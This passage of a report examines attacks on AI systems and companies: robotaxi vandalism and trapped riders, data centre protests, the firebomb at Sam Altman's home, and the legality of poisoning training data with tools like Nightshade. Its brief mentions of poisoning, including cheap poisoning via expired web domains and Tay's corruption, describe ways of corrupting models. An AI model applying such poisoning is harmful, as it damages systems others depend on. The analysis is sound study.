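Some critics and journalists suspected that the crowds were attacking surveillance. Waymo's cars have cameras facing in every direction, and the police in Los Angeles have used their footage in investigations. A protester who fears deportation, or fears it for a neighbour, has a reason to dislike a vehicle that records the street. The people who lit the fires did not give this explanation themselves, and the slogans they sprayed on the cars were about ICE.

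Waymo said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had singled out its cars, some of which had been dropping off passengers nearby. The company has an interest in this explanation, but the crowds also damaged rental scooters, which have nothing to do with AI. An empty car that won't drive through people is easy to burn at any protest. Most likely, the protest was about immigration and the cars were at hand, and dislike of cameras or technology companies made some people happier to burn them.

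### Riders trapped inside

A robotaxi that stops for an attacker can trap its passengers. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times story published by The Star, describes an attack in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows of a Waymo car carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, tried to lift it, and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo said that it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be safe with the doors locked. The software doesn't let riders take the wheel. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

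This attacker was angry about robots but threatened to kill three people. He stated his motive more plainly than almost anyone else in these cases, and Fulop did not think he was on drugs.

On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo car at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco with one passenger, Sherman Watson, in the front seat. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), the car stayed where it was after one of the men grabbed the bumper. They climbed on it and smashed its windows. Watson asked Waymo's remote staff to move the car, but they declined. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson couldn't sound the horn. Watson thought he would be killed. He may have been cut by the glass, and he later sought therapy.

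Nobody has established why the two men attacked Watson's car. It was late at night, and they may have been drunk, bored or looking for a fight. They are not reported to have said anything about robots, so there is not enough evidence in the published accounts to call the attack a protest.

Some people block robotaxis only to harass or threaten the passenger. In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo car carrying a San Francisco technologist and harassed her while it waited for them to move. In Los Angeles five men on electric bikes surrounded another rider's car, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. Neither incident was sabotage of an AI system, but the men relied on the same rule that Safe Street Rebel used. A company can't easily design a car that stops for protesters but drives away from robbers.

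Both of these riders still saw advantages in having no driver. The woman said human drivers had made her uncomfortable too, and the man thought a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Fulop disagreed. He stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

### Eggs in Denver

Waymo started carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, and soon afterwards a man started throwing eggs at its cars. He pulls up in front of a Waymo, surrounds it with traffic cones so that it can't leave, and throws the eggs. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes Waymo's count of at least 30 attacks, of which the company had reported seven to the police.

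The man's identity and motive were still unknown in early December. The best clue is the Corolla, which belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Lyft competes with Waymo, so he may be a driver who fears losing his living to a machine, as the Yorkshire croppers did. But the lease does not prove that he drives for Lyft, and even a Lyft driver might throw eggs for fun. Still, the number of attacks and the trouble he takes with the cones suggest a settled dislike of these cars.

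The 30 attacks have done no permanent damage, but Waymo had to take the cars out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning, which is less than $70 per attack if it covers all of them. Prosecutors declined to file charges because they did not think a crime had occurred, though they are still looking for a legal way to stop the man responsible.

### Are attacks becoming more common?

Nobody outside the companies can say whether attacks on robotaxis are becoming more common per mile driven, because no fleet-wide count of attacks is public. Mileage figures are available for Waymo, whose cars have now covered more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

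The closest thing to a rate comes from Chandler. At the end of 2018 Waymo's vans in Arizona were covering about 25,000 miles a day. If they had driven that far every day for two years, the total would have been

25,000 × 730 ≈ 18 million miles

21 attacks ÷ 18 million miles ≈ 1.2 attacks per million miles

The vans presumably drove less at first, so the true rate was probably higher. At 1.2 attacks per million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would be attacked nearly five times a week, or about 240 times a year. This is only a rough estimate, since the Chandler vans had people at the wheel and drove mostly in one suburban area. But it shows that a much larger fleet should produce a steady stream of news stories about attacks, even if people are no more hostile than they were in 2018.

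A few people can also distort the count, since one person could double a city's total without any change in public opinion. Prosecutors and police attribute about 50 attacks to three individuals: the 17 tyre slashings of June 2024, four San Francisco incidents that led to charges (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025), and the 30 eggings in Denver.

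Waymo has consistently described attacks as rare. It called them "extremely rare" in KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019), and called the harassment of riders "exceedingly rare" in a 2024 statement to KQED. This is probably true. The company gave 15 million rides in 2025, so even if passengers had been trapped on 100 of them, that would have been one ride in 150,000. Waymo could settle the question by publishing its own count, which should be easy to compile from camera footage and support calls.

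For an ordinary passenger, a crash is probably a bigger danger than an attack. Waymo's data show that its cars have about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers do over the same distance in the same cities. Even if that figure somewhat overstates the safety advantage, rare attacks are unlikely to cancel it out. The advantage does little to reassure a passenger during an attack, and it doesn't excuse the company from dealing with attacks.

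### What Waymo does about it

Waymo helps trapped riders mainly by phone. After the January attack, a spokeswoman said support staff had stayed on the line with the passengers throughout. The company also works with the police and can keep its cars out of risky areas, as it did in parts of Chandler and in downtown Los Angeles during the protests. This protects the cars and future riders, but it also takes the service away from residents and can reward the attacker.

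The strongest objection to Waymo's policy is that it leaves riders in danger while the company waits for the attacker to lose interest. Fulop said, "This can't be the policy to be trapped there." But SFist (2026) pointed out that a car trying to get away might hit the attacker or a passer-by. A human driver in fear of his life may take that chance, and most people would forgive him. A company that programmed thousands of cars to do the same would need them to correctly distinguish attackers from other people close to the car, such as police officers or pedestrians who have just fallen over.

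Waymo's refusal to drive at people is therefore reasonable, but its assurance about locked doors is not. Fulop thinks the locked doors protected his group only because the man kept moving from window to window, and locked doors didn't keep the glass off Watson. A company could also help riders without moving the car, such as by letting them sound the horn. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* argues that driving has a social side that these cars lack, and riders notice the lack most during an attack.

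Waymo's willingness to share video and support prosecutions has varied. In Chandler, backup drivers told police the company preferred not to prosecute, and one employee said officers would need a warrant for the footage. A spokeswoman denied that Waymo was trying to avoid bad publicity and said it had given the police photos and videos. By 2024 footage from the cars was central to the tyre-slashing case, and police in Denver have pictures of the egg thrower. But when Watson asked for the video of the attack on him, Waymo refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. San Francisco police classed the attack as "malicious mischief", and Barmann reports that they can't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wants to press charges, which would let the company decide whether anyone investigates an attack on its customer.

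Sharing video more freely would help people like Watson, but critics who call the fleet a surveillance system would have another example each time the footage helped convict someone. Waymo could reduce this conflict by giving footage to riders who were attacked, without making it generally easier for police to get recordings of the street.

### Cars that freeze without any help

Many complaints from residents are about robotaxis that stop without being sabotaged. In 2023 San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses, trams and other traffic. That year, about ten robotaxis stopped together on the narrow streets of North Beach and couldn't clear the road. The city's fire chief said her department had logged 66 incidents involving driverless cars in just over a year.

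The worst consequence is delay in an emergency. In 2026 a driverless car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. It blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers got in and drove it away. Nobody had tampered with the car, but sabotage could cause the same delay. A protester who checks that a car is empty before immobilising it on a busy street still can't know whether an ambulance will soon need to get past.

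A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many Waymo cars stuck because they couldn't get through junctions where the traffic lights were out. Crowds and heavy traffic for the fireworks on 4 July 2026 had a similar effect. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. He wanted Waymo to share more information with the city and to prove that its cars could cope with such events before deploying them. Uber also blamed Waymo in a letter to the city, though as a competitor it had an interest in doing so. Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches, which doesn't explain what went wrong on 4 July.

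These failures show that opposition to robotaxis is not just fear of new technology. Any driver would understand the complaint of someone stuck behind a row of frozen robotaxis. But the attackers may not have been acting on that complaint. Nobody has linked the two men who smashed Watson's car to the power cut, and they attacked it two months before the fireworks.

Residents who want the cars to stop freezing and riders who want them to escape from attackers are, in effect, both asking for software that moves more readily when a situation is unclear. Tandon and colleagues recommend teaching the cars to follow gestures and spoken instructions from people such as police officers, and giving remote staff more ability to guide them. Waymo's software already drives somewhat more assertively than it used to, according to SFist, though it is still very cautious near crosswalks. Cars that froze less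 often would annoy fewer people and be harder to trap, but they could also put pedestrians at greater risk. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged in 2023 would have been better off if it had stayed where it was.

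## Attacks on data centres and AI laboratories

AI companies train models and run them for customers in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Like the textile mills the Luddites attacked, data centres are expensive, conspicuous and impossible to move. In 2026 opponents vandalised a research institute in Montreal and attacked Microsoft building work in Amsterdam. As far as is known, these attacks did little damage, and most opposition to data centres consists of protests, public meetings and votes. A man also threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, though this was not sabotage of an AI system.

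### Broken windows in Montreal

At about 11:45 p.m. on 15 September 2026, a group smashed several windows at Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and sprayed graffiti on the building. Police believed about ten people took part and arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). They later released her without conditions, according to Wilkins' *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (2026). Vandals also hit a nearby AI company's building. "Ransack" in Wilkins' title seems too strong, since police described broken windows and painted walls but did not mention anyone going inside.

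The vandalism at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, happened just as an AI summit was starting, and one of the slogans was "burn the data centers", according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026). It is unclear from the slogan whether the group was worried about jobs, the climate or human survival. Mila would be an odd target for anyone worried about human survival, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control.

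The attack was closer to ordinary vandalism than to the sabotage the slogan called for. Broken office windows cost an institute money without making any model work worse. Like the boss's gold watch in the note to Pouget's pamphlet, they belong to the employer but have nothing to do with production.

### Balloons and a break-in in Amsterdam

In July 2026, members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons full of acidic liquid at a data centre that Microsoft was building in Amsterdam. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* that the group said the liquid would damage the concrete and make the steel rust faster. By this account, the group meant to weaken the building, which makes the action sabotage.

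Nobody has established whether the balloons did any physical damage. Publicity may have been the main purpose, as it often is for Extinction Rebellion, whose members once used glue and bicycle locks to barricade the entrance of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Even an exaggerated claim can cost the owner money, because a builder who hears that someone has put acid on the foundations may have to pay for an inspection, just as a developer who suspects poisoned data has to pay to check it.

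Extinction Rebellion said the data centre Microsoft was building in the Netherlands exploited a loophole in the rules against "hyperscalers", the largest data centres, and would use a huge amount of power in an area already short of it. According to ServerNews' *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах* (2026), a Russian trade report, the group also blamed AI for taking jobs and stealing content, and was preparing more actions. The complaint about power would apply equally to a data centre that did no AI work.

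In a much larger action on 6 November, protesters broke into the construction site of a new Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam, where some climbed a crane and set off flares. Police detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, according to *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026). Nathan Timmer of the group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") said the protesters wanted to stop construction because the building would serve only "AI slop", warfare, surveillance and genocide. Microsoft said it respected people's right to express their views peacefully but did not condone acts that were illegal or endangered anyone.

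Officers seized tools for breaking into the site but let the protesters go on and demonstrate, according to the police account in Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Some then forced their way in. Police reported damage to the site and found items among the protesters' belongings that they suspected had come from it.

The occupation meets the definition of sabotage because the occupiers were trying to stop the project, though it was closer to a blockade than to machine breaking. Police were escorting them out by late afternoon, so Microsoft probably lost a day's work and had to make some repairs.

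None of these acts is known to have interrupted any computing. The Montreal targets were office buildings, and the Amsterdam data centres were unfinished. Cutting the power to a working data centre could interrupt computing, but would not destroy a model that the company had also stored elsewhere. Many data centres also run ordinary cloud services, so an outage might affect a clinic or a small business that had never used AI.

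### Opposition by lawful means

Most opponents of data centres did not attack them. On the day of the Amsterdam break-in, a dozen people gathered outside a data centre on the edge of Berlin, and about 100 protested in front of the Polish parliament. Corder and Naishadham report that dozens of groups had planned events in 15 European countries over two days. On 10 October more than 1,000 people, including representatives of about 40 local committees, had met in Milan to demand a moratorium on new projects.

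In the United States, opposition had put about $130 billion of data centre investment at risk by mid-August 2026, according to Wilkins. For comparison, Corder and Naishadham cite a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that the country will attract $15.1 trillion of spending on data centres from 2026 through 2050. That is an average of

$15.1 trillion ÷ 25 years ≈ $600 billion a year

so the investment at risk equals more than a fifth of an average year's spending. Money at risk is not money lost, though. A company can wait out a delay or build in a more welcoming county, and spending will not be spread evenly over the 25 years.

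Even so, lawful opposition probably costs AI companies far more than sabotage does. If they lose just 1% of the $130 billion, the loss will be $1.3 billion, at least 1,300 times the value of the five robotaxis that crowds burned in Los Angeles. Opponents also have some political power. Days before the Amsterdam break-in, American voters elected many Democrats who had promised to clamp down on data centres.

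Arrest figures are a poor measure of sabotage. Wilkins reports that American police have arrested scores of people who protested or defied officials at local meetings about data centres. Some may have broken the law, but shouting at a council meeting does not damage computers. In Amsterdam, police suspected nearly everyone they detained of trespassing but only a few of damaging property, according to InternetUA's *У Нідерландах затримали до 200 учасників протесту проти будівництва дата-центру Microsoft* (2026), which relays a report from the German news agency dpa.

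### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling to San Francisco to kill Altman.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to break the glass doors with a chair (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He allegedly said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police reported finding incendiary devices, kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document argued against AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors say he also admitted in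 it to trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him.

The alleged attack on Altman was not sabotage of an AI system, because the target was a person whose death would not have changed how ChatGPT worked. A fire at the headquarters might have disrupted the company, but planning to kill the people inside a building is planning murder, even if the planner also hopes to destroy equipment.

People who break machines have sometimes gone on to attack people. Some Yorkshire croppers turned to killing mill owners after soldiers drove them back from Rawfolds mill. Moreno-Gama's case doesn't fit that pattern, since prosecutors have not accused him of sabotaging any AI system before the attack.

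The state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home. They carry sentences from 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The federal charges carry up to 20 years for explosives and up to 10 for an unregistered firearm. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the accused man meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

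Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that prosecutors were exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness by turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. A court must decide whether he intended to kill, but even if he meant only to burn the gate, he attacked a home rather than an AI system.

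In June, police were also trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*.

At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of a trial, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

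Two days after the firebomb, police arrested two people over a possible gunshot near Altman's home. OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his home, according to *Two arrested in possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The incident should not count as an attack by opponents of AI.

### Research on anti-technology extremism

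Researchers were studying violent opposition to technology long before the attack on Altman's home. Jordyn Abrams reviews some of their work in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. She distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy a technology or industrial society from those who combine hostility to technology with another cause.

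The first kind draws most on the ideas of Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who killed three people with home-made bombs. Kaczynski argued that the industrial system was beyond human control and that people were not suited to living in it. The extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano has traced similar ideas among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. These movements want to destroy technology for different reasons, but Lubrano found that they all see it as a "mega-machine" whose parts depend on one another.

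Someone who sees AI as one part of a single mega-machine will not be satisfied by concessions such as a licence fee, a better contract or a safer robotaxi, because these leave the machine running. Such a person might consider a power line or a railway as good a target as a data centre.

Most of the people in these cases don't want to dismantle industrial society. The artists who use Glaze want to keep their customers, and the DoorDash couriers wanted $7 an order. Geef Tegengas has a radical programme, using blockades against fossil fuels, capitalism, military expansion and big technology projects, but even it doesn't aim to dismantle industrial society, and in this case it was trying to stop one building.

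Abrams argues that anti-technology posts on social media may lead to violence, either by people who hate technology or by other extremists who exploit the same grievances. She supports this with selected cases, which can show that this happens but not how many people become violent this way. She also accepts that many of the grievances are legitimate.

She quotes a 2026 study of American adults that found "a robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence. In statistics, "robust" usually means that a result holds up when researchers analyse the data in different ways, not that the association is large. The association also does not show that fear of technology causes support for violence. Someone who has lost a job or stopped trusting the government might become more afraid of technology and more willing to excuse violence. People who already approve of political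 violence may also be drawn to frightening accounts of AI.

Supporting violence in a survey is also very different from committing it. If 100 million Americans feared technology and ten of them attacked someone because of that fear in a year, the rate would be one in 10 million. The police could therefore infer almost nothing about whether someone is dangerous from their fear of AI.

AI companies may contribute to the problem. Experts cited by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, blame talk of AI as both disruptive and inevitable, which can make people desperate. This is plausible, since people who believe that votes and petitions can't change anything have less reason to limit themselves to those methods. Although this doesn't excuse firebombing, it suggests that executives who tell the public it has no choice are being unwise as well as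 arrogant.

### One label for all of them?

The phrase "anti-technology extremism" can make lawful critics look dangerous. If it covers a man accused of attempted murder, ten people who broke windows and a thousand who stood in a square in Milan, people will judge the thousand by the man's alleged crime. This matters more if police or companies use the label to decide whom to monitor.

Two groups came to the site of the Amsterdam protest. According to InternetUA, the climate campaign Fossielvrij NL planned a demonstration about data centres' energy use, while members of Geef Tegengas tried to cut through the fence. The headline in Tom's Hardware put "hundreds arrested", a protest that "turns violent" and the wider coalition's demand for a halt to data centres in a single sentence. A hurried reader could easily conclude that everyone who made the demand had joined the attempted break-in.

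Researchers can reply that they need a broad category because ideas and people move between movements. Someone who studied only firebombers would not learn where their ideas came from, or why nearly everyone else with similar ideas never hurts anybody. Abrams's own "sliding scale" covers violence motivated by hostility to technology and excludes peaceful protesters.

That is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't justify using the label for everyone who dislikes AI. Abrams opens with the spread of anti-AI feeling and turns to past violence in her next sentence, and a less careful writer could easily treat that feeling as a warning sign of violence. It is safer to classify people by what they do. On that basis, Fossielvrij NL held a demonstration, Geef Tegengas organised a trespass, and some of the trespassers may have committed theft or criminal damage. If police treated all of them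 as extremists, the demonstrators would have less reason to stay outside the fence next time.

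## Which acts are lawful, and which can be justified

In the United States and Britain, burning a robotaxi is a serious crime, while declining a delivery is lawful. It is unclear whether an artist may publish a picture she altered to ruin someone else's model. No company is known to have sued an artist for using Glaze or Nightshade, so lawyers must argue from other cases, including one about a union that flooded a house builder with emails.

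### Eggs, cones and fire

Denver prosecutors have not charged the man who throws eggs at Waymo's cars. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman said, Tangermann reports. According to Stumpf, Waymo disagrees and counts the cleaning bill and its cars' time out of service as damage.

The spokesman's reasoning fits Colorado's offence of criminal mischief, which requires damage to someone else's property. But Colorado also punishes criminal tampering, which includes interfering with someone's property to annoy or inconvenience them. Boxing in a taxi with cones and pelting it with eggs seems to count as tampering even if the paint isn't damaged.

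English courts have sometimes found criminal damage where property only needed cleaning. In *Hardman* (1986), anti-nuclear protesters had painted silhouettes on a pavement in paint that rain would have washed away. The court found criminal damage because the council had paid to remove the paint. Eight years earlier, another court had cleared a boy who spat on a policeman's raincoat, since a damp cloth would have cleaned it. Throwing eggs at a driverless taxi is closer to *Hardman* if the taxi has to be taken out of service.

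In California, the threshold for a more serious vandalism charge is $400 of damage. The San Francisco District Attorney alleged more than $400 of damage in each of the 17 tyre-slashing counts of 2024. A man charged in 2025 over other attacks on Waymo cars faced three counts above the threshold and one below it. The Denver eggings, at less than $70 an attack, would fall well below California's threshold.

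Putting a traffic cone on a car's bonnet may be unlawful even if it damages nothing. California's vehicle code forbids tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent. In Britain, interfering with a vehicle or leaving an object in the road carries up to seven years in prison if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.

Arson is clearly unlawful. US federal law sets a minimum sentence of five years in prison for burning a vehicle used in interstate commerce, and the maximum sentence for arson in England is life. A political motive rarely helps the defendant. After a jury acquitted four people who had toppled a slave trader's statue in Bristol, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2022 that human rights law does not protect protesters who cause significant damage.

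### Can a picture damage a computer?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The part that matters most here applies to anyone who

1. knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command,
2. intentionally causes damage as a result,
3. does so without authorization, and
4. damages a protected computer, which means almost any computer connected to the internet.

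"Damage" means impairing the "integrity or availability" of data, software or a computer system. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* gives the example of a hacker who makes a computer behave in ways its owner did not intend. Making a model draw cats when people ask for dogs would seem to qualify. A company that sues must usually also show at least $5,000 in losses.

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that poisoning very likely violates this provision, because the poisoned inputs are code or commands, the attacker knowingly transmits them, and they impair the system's integrity. Their example is a customer who corrupts a service through its feedback channel, as internet users did in 2016 when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist remarks within a day. An employee who enters false ratings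 into her company's AI tool does something similar. The case of an artist who poisons her pictures is less similar, because she sends the developer nothing until its crawler requests a picture.

Two of the same researchers had been more cautious in an earlier paper, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018). They called poisoning only "plausibly" a violation, and asked when an innocuous input becomes malicious and when a model counts as damaged. These questions are hard to answer for image generators, which already made errors, such as drawing dogs with too many legs, before anyone poisoned them.

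The best argument on the other side comes from Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking*. They imagine the founder of a driverless car company who defaces stop signs so that a rival's cars will misread them. A prosecutor could argue that he transmitted information to the cars. But he bypassed no security and broke no terms of service, and they think it is a stretch to say that a small change to the visible world is a transmission in the way that flooding a website with traffic is. The same reasoning would help an artist, who only changes something a machine will look at, and someone who puts a cone on a car.

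The closest actual case is *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The union accused the builder Pulte Homes of firing workers for supporting it, then hired an automatic dialling service and urged members to "fight back" by emailing three executives. Thousands of calls and emails kept customers from getting through and stopped staff from using their inboxes. The court held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the owner's ability to use it. Pulte had to allege that the union meant to cause damage, but not that it knew exactly what would happen.

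The judges rejected Pulte's separate claim of unauthorized access because anyone could call or email the company, but they let the damage claim go ahead. They also held that the labour dispute did not keep the claim out of court. So a saboteur can't rely on having used a public channel or having a grievance against an employer. The judges did not find the union liable, though, and the case concerned messages that the union had sent into Pulte's systems.

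Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is worded more broadly. It covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and either intends to impair a program or the reliability of data or is reckless about doing so. It requires no minimum loss, and the maximum sentence is ten years. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court ruled that a company that accepts email does not consent to a flood intended to disrupt it, any more than a householder consents to having his letterbox choked with rubbish. An artist who posts poisoned images on her own site is in a different position, because she sends the developer nothing. The developer's crawler copies the images from her site, and may do so despite a notice asking it not to.

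Owning the website can't be a complete defence, however. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of a large image collection for about $60 by buying expired web addresses that the collection still pointed to. That attacker would own the sites too. The artist has a better defence because she publishes her own work for people to see, and would do so even if no crawler existed.

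Intent also matters. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2015 ruling, *QVC v. Resultly*, that causing damage through recklessness or negligence is not enough for the American offence. In that case, a crawler had overloaded a shopping channel's website, and the court was not persuaded that the crawler's operator meant any harm. A company that carelessly knocks a website offline may therefore not be liable, even though the same law covers a website owner who poisons the company's model in return. Poison Fountain's operators have made their intent easier to prove by announcing that they want to "inflict damage", which is nearly the wording of the statute. The Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), would not protect them.

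Proving who caused the damage would be harder. Suppose 5,000 artists each post 20 altered pictures, and a developer spends $1 million cleaning its data:

$1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = $200 per artist

The developer could meet the $5,000 threshold only by showing that many people had acted together. If their tool came with instructions to coordinate on a single concept, which is how Nightshade works best, the developer would have some evidence of this.

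The Supreme Court narrowed another part of the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. This makes it harder to treat a driver who breaks an app's rules as a hacker. Calo and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine pay out. The court declined to call this hacking because he had not bypassed any security. A courier who presses "decline" has an even stronger defense against a charge of hacking.

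*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still calls the Act's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question". Companies have other options, such as suing for breach of contract, and prosecutors can charge fraud where someone lies for money. An artist who uses Glaze on her own site is probably safe. An employee who falsifies training examples is at much greater risk, and her employer can fire her without relying on a computer crime statute.

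### Strikes, slowdowns and wet concrete

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, most private-sector employees in the United States may act together over pay and conditions, and an employer may not fire them for it. This generally protects a strike in which everyone stops work, but not a slowdown. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, upheld the firing of men who had loaded timber more slowly after a pay cut. Unlike strikers, who give up their wages, the loaders kept collecting theirs while deciding for themselves how much work to do. The same rule applies to workers who refuse only some of their tasks.

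Office staff who walk out together over a new AI tool have much stronger legal protection than staff who stay at their desks and refuse to use it, and someone who secretly feeds the tool false corrections has none. The Glasgow dockers Pouget described won their raise by working badly on purpose, but American law would have allowed their employer to fire them.

In Britain, a union that holds a proper ballot and gives notice may call for action short of a strike without being liable for the broken contracts. Its members may still go unpaid. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council officer did all his work for five weeks except answering councillors' enquiries, which later took him about three hours to clear. The Court of Appeal held that the council owed him no pay for the five weeks. A ballot and notice are not a defence to criminal damage.

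The American rule on damage comes from *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2023. Glacier sold ready-mixed concrete in Washington state. In August 2017 its drivers walked out after the company had loaded the day's trucks, and at least 16 of them brought full trucks back. If concrete stops turning, it hardens and can wreck the truck. Glacier saved the trucks but lost the concrete, and sued the union for intentionally destroying its property.

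Federal labour law normally keeps state courts out of such disputes, but SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court rules against union over strike liability* (2023) reports that eight of the nine justices agreed this strike was not arguably protected. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Glacier Northwest, Inc. v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*, strikers must take "reasonable precautions" to protect the employer's property from "foreseeable, aggravated, and imminent danger" when they suddenly stop work. The union would not have lost merely because the goods were perishable. The majority stressed that the drivers had turned up as if to make deliveries, which led Glacier to mix the concrete.

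The Court had to assume Glacier's account was true because there had been no trial. Harrington, in *Supreme Court Attacks Right to Strike, Impact Remains Unclear*, objects that the Court used the employer's version to weaken the right to strike. OnLabor's *June 2, 2023* (2023) reports the calmer view of Benjamin Sachs, a Harvard labour lawyer, that the ruling is tied closely to its facts. Either way, if drivers can be liable for leaving at the wrong moment, workers who spoil data on purpose can't expect protection. The duty to take precautions would matter more to a robotaxi company's remote staff. They could strike, but would be wise to make sure first that the cars on the road had parked safely.

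Drivers and couriers have less legal protection because the 1935 Act excludes independent contractors. An app company can drop a courier for joining a campaign without violating the Act. Competition law is another risk, since independent businesses that agree on a price may be guilty of price-fixing. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused court-appointed work until their fees went up. #DeclineNow's $7 minimum looks similar. But in 2022 a federal appeals court sided with jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race for the pay they were offered, holding that contractors in a labour dispute can be exempt from competition law.

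The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers", entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Two years later, however, it decided that Deliveroo riders could not force the company to bargain with their union, largely because they were free to send someone else in their place.

### An argument for sabotage

An illegal act can be right and a lawful one can be wrong, so a defender of sabotage need not win in court. He does need to establish that

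1. the AI system wrongs people,
2. lawful remedies are closed to them or too slow,
3. the act is likely to help, and
4. the harm is proportionate and falls on whoever is responsible.

If an act meets all of these conditions, there is little to say against it except that it is illegal. But the acts in this report tend to fail one or another of them.

Artists have a good claim to have been wronged. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, describes companies that train models on work from the internet without regard to consent or ownership, and employers that then use the models to replace artists. Taking artists' work wrongs them in a way that losing customers to a cheaper competitor usually doesn't, however much the loss hurts. A courier offered an order that pays less than the petrol it requires also has a complaint, though he can refuse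 the order.

Poison Fountain's operators allege the gravest wrong, a threat to the human species. The worry is reasonable, and if they are right, a few bugs in a coding assistant are a minor harm by comparison. The weak part of their case is the claim that the sabotage will help. Most of the people who burned robotaxis gave no reason. The cars film the street and sometimes block a bus, but those are weak reasons for arson.

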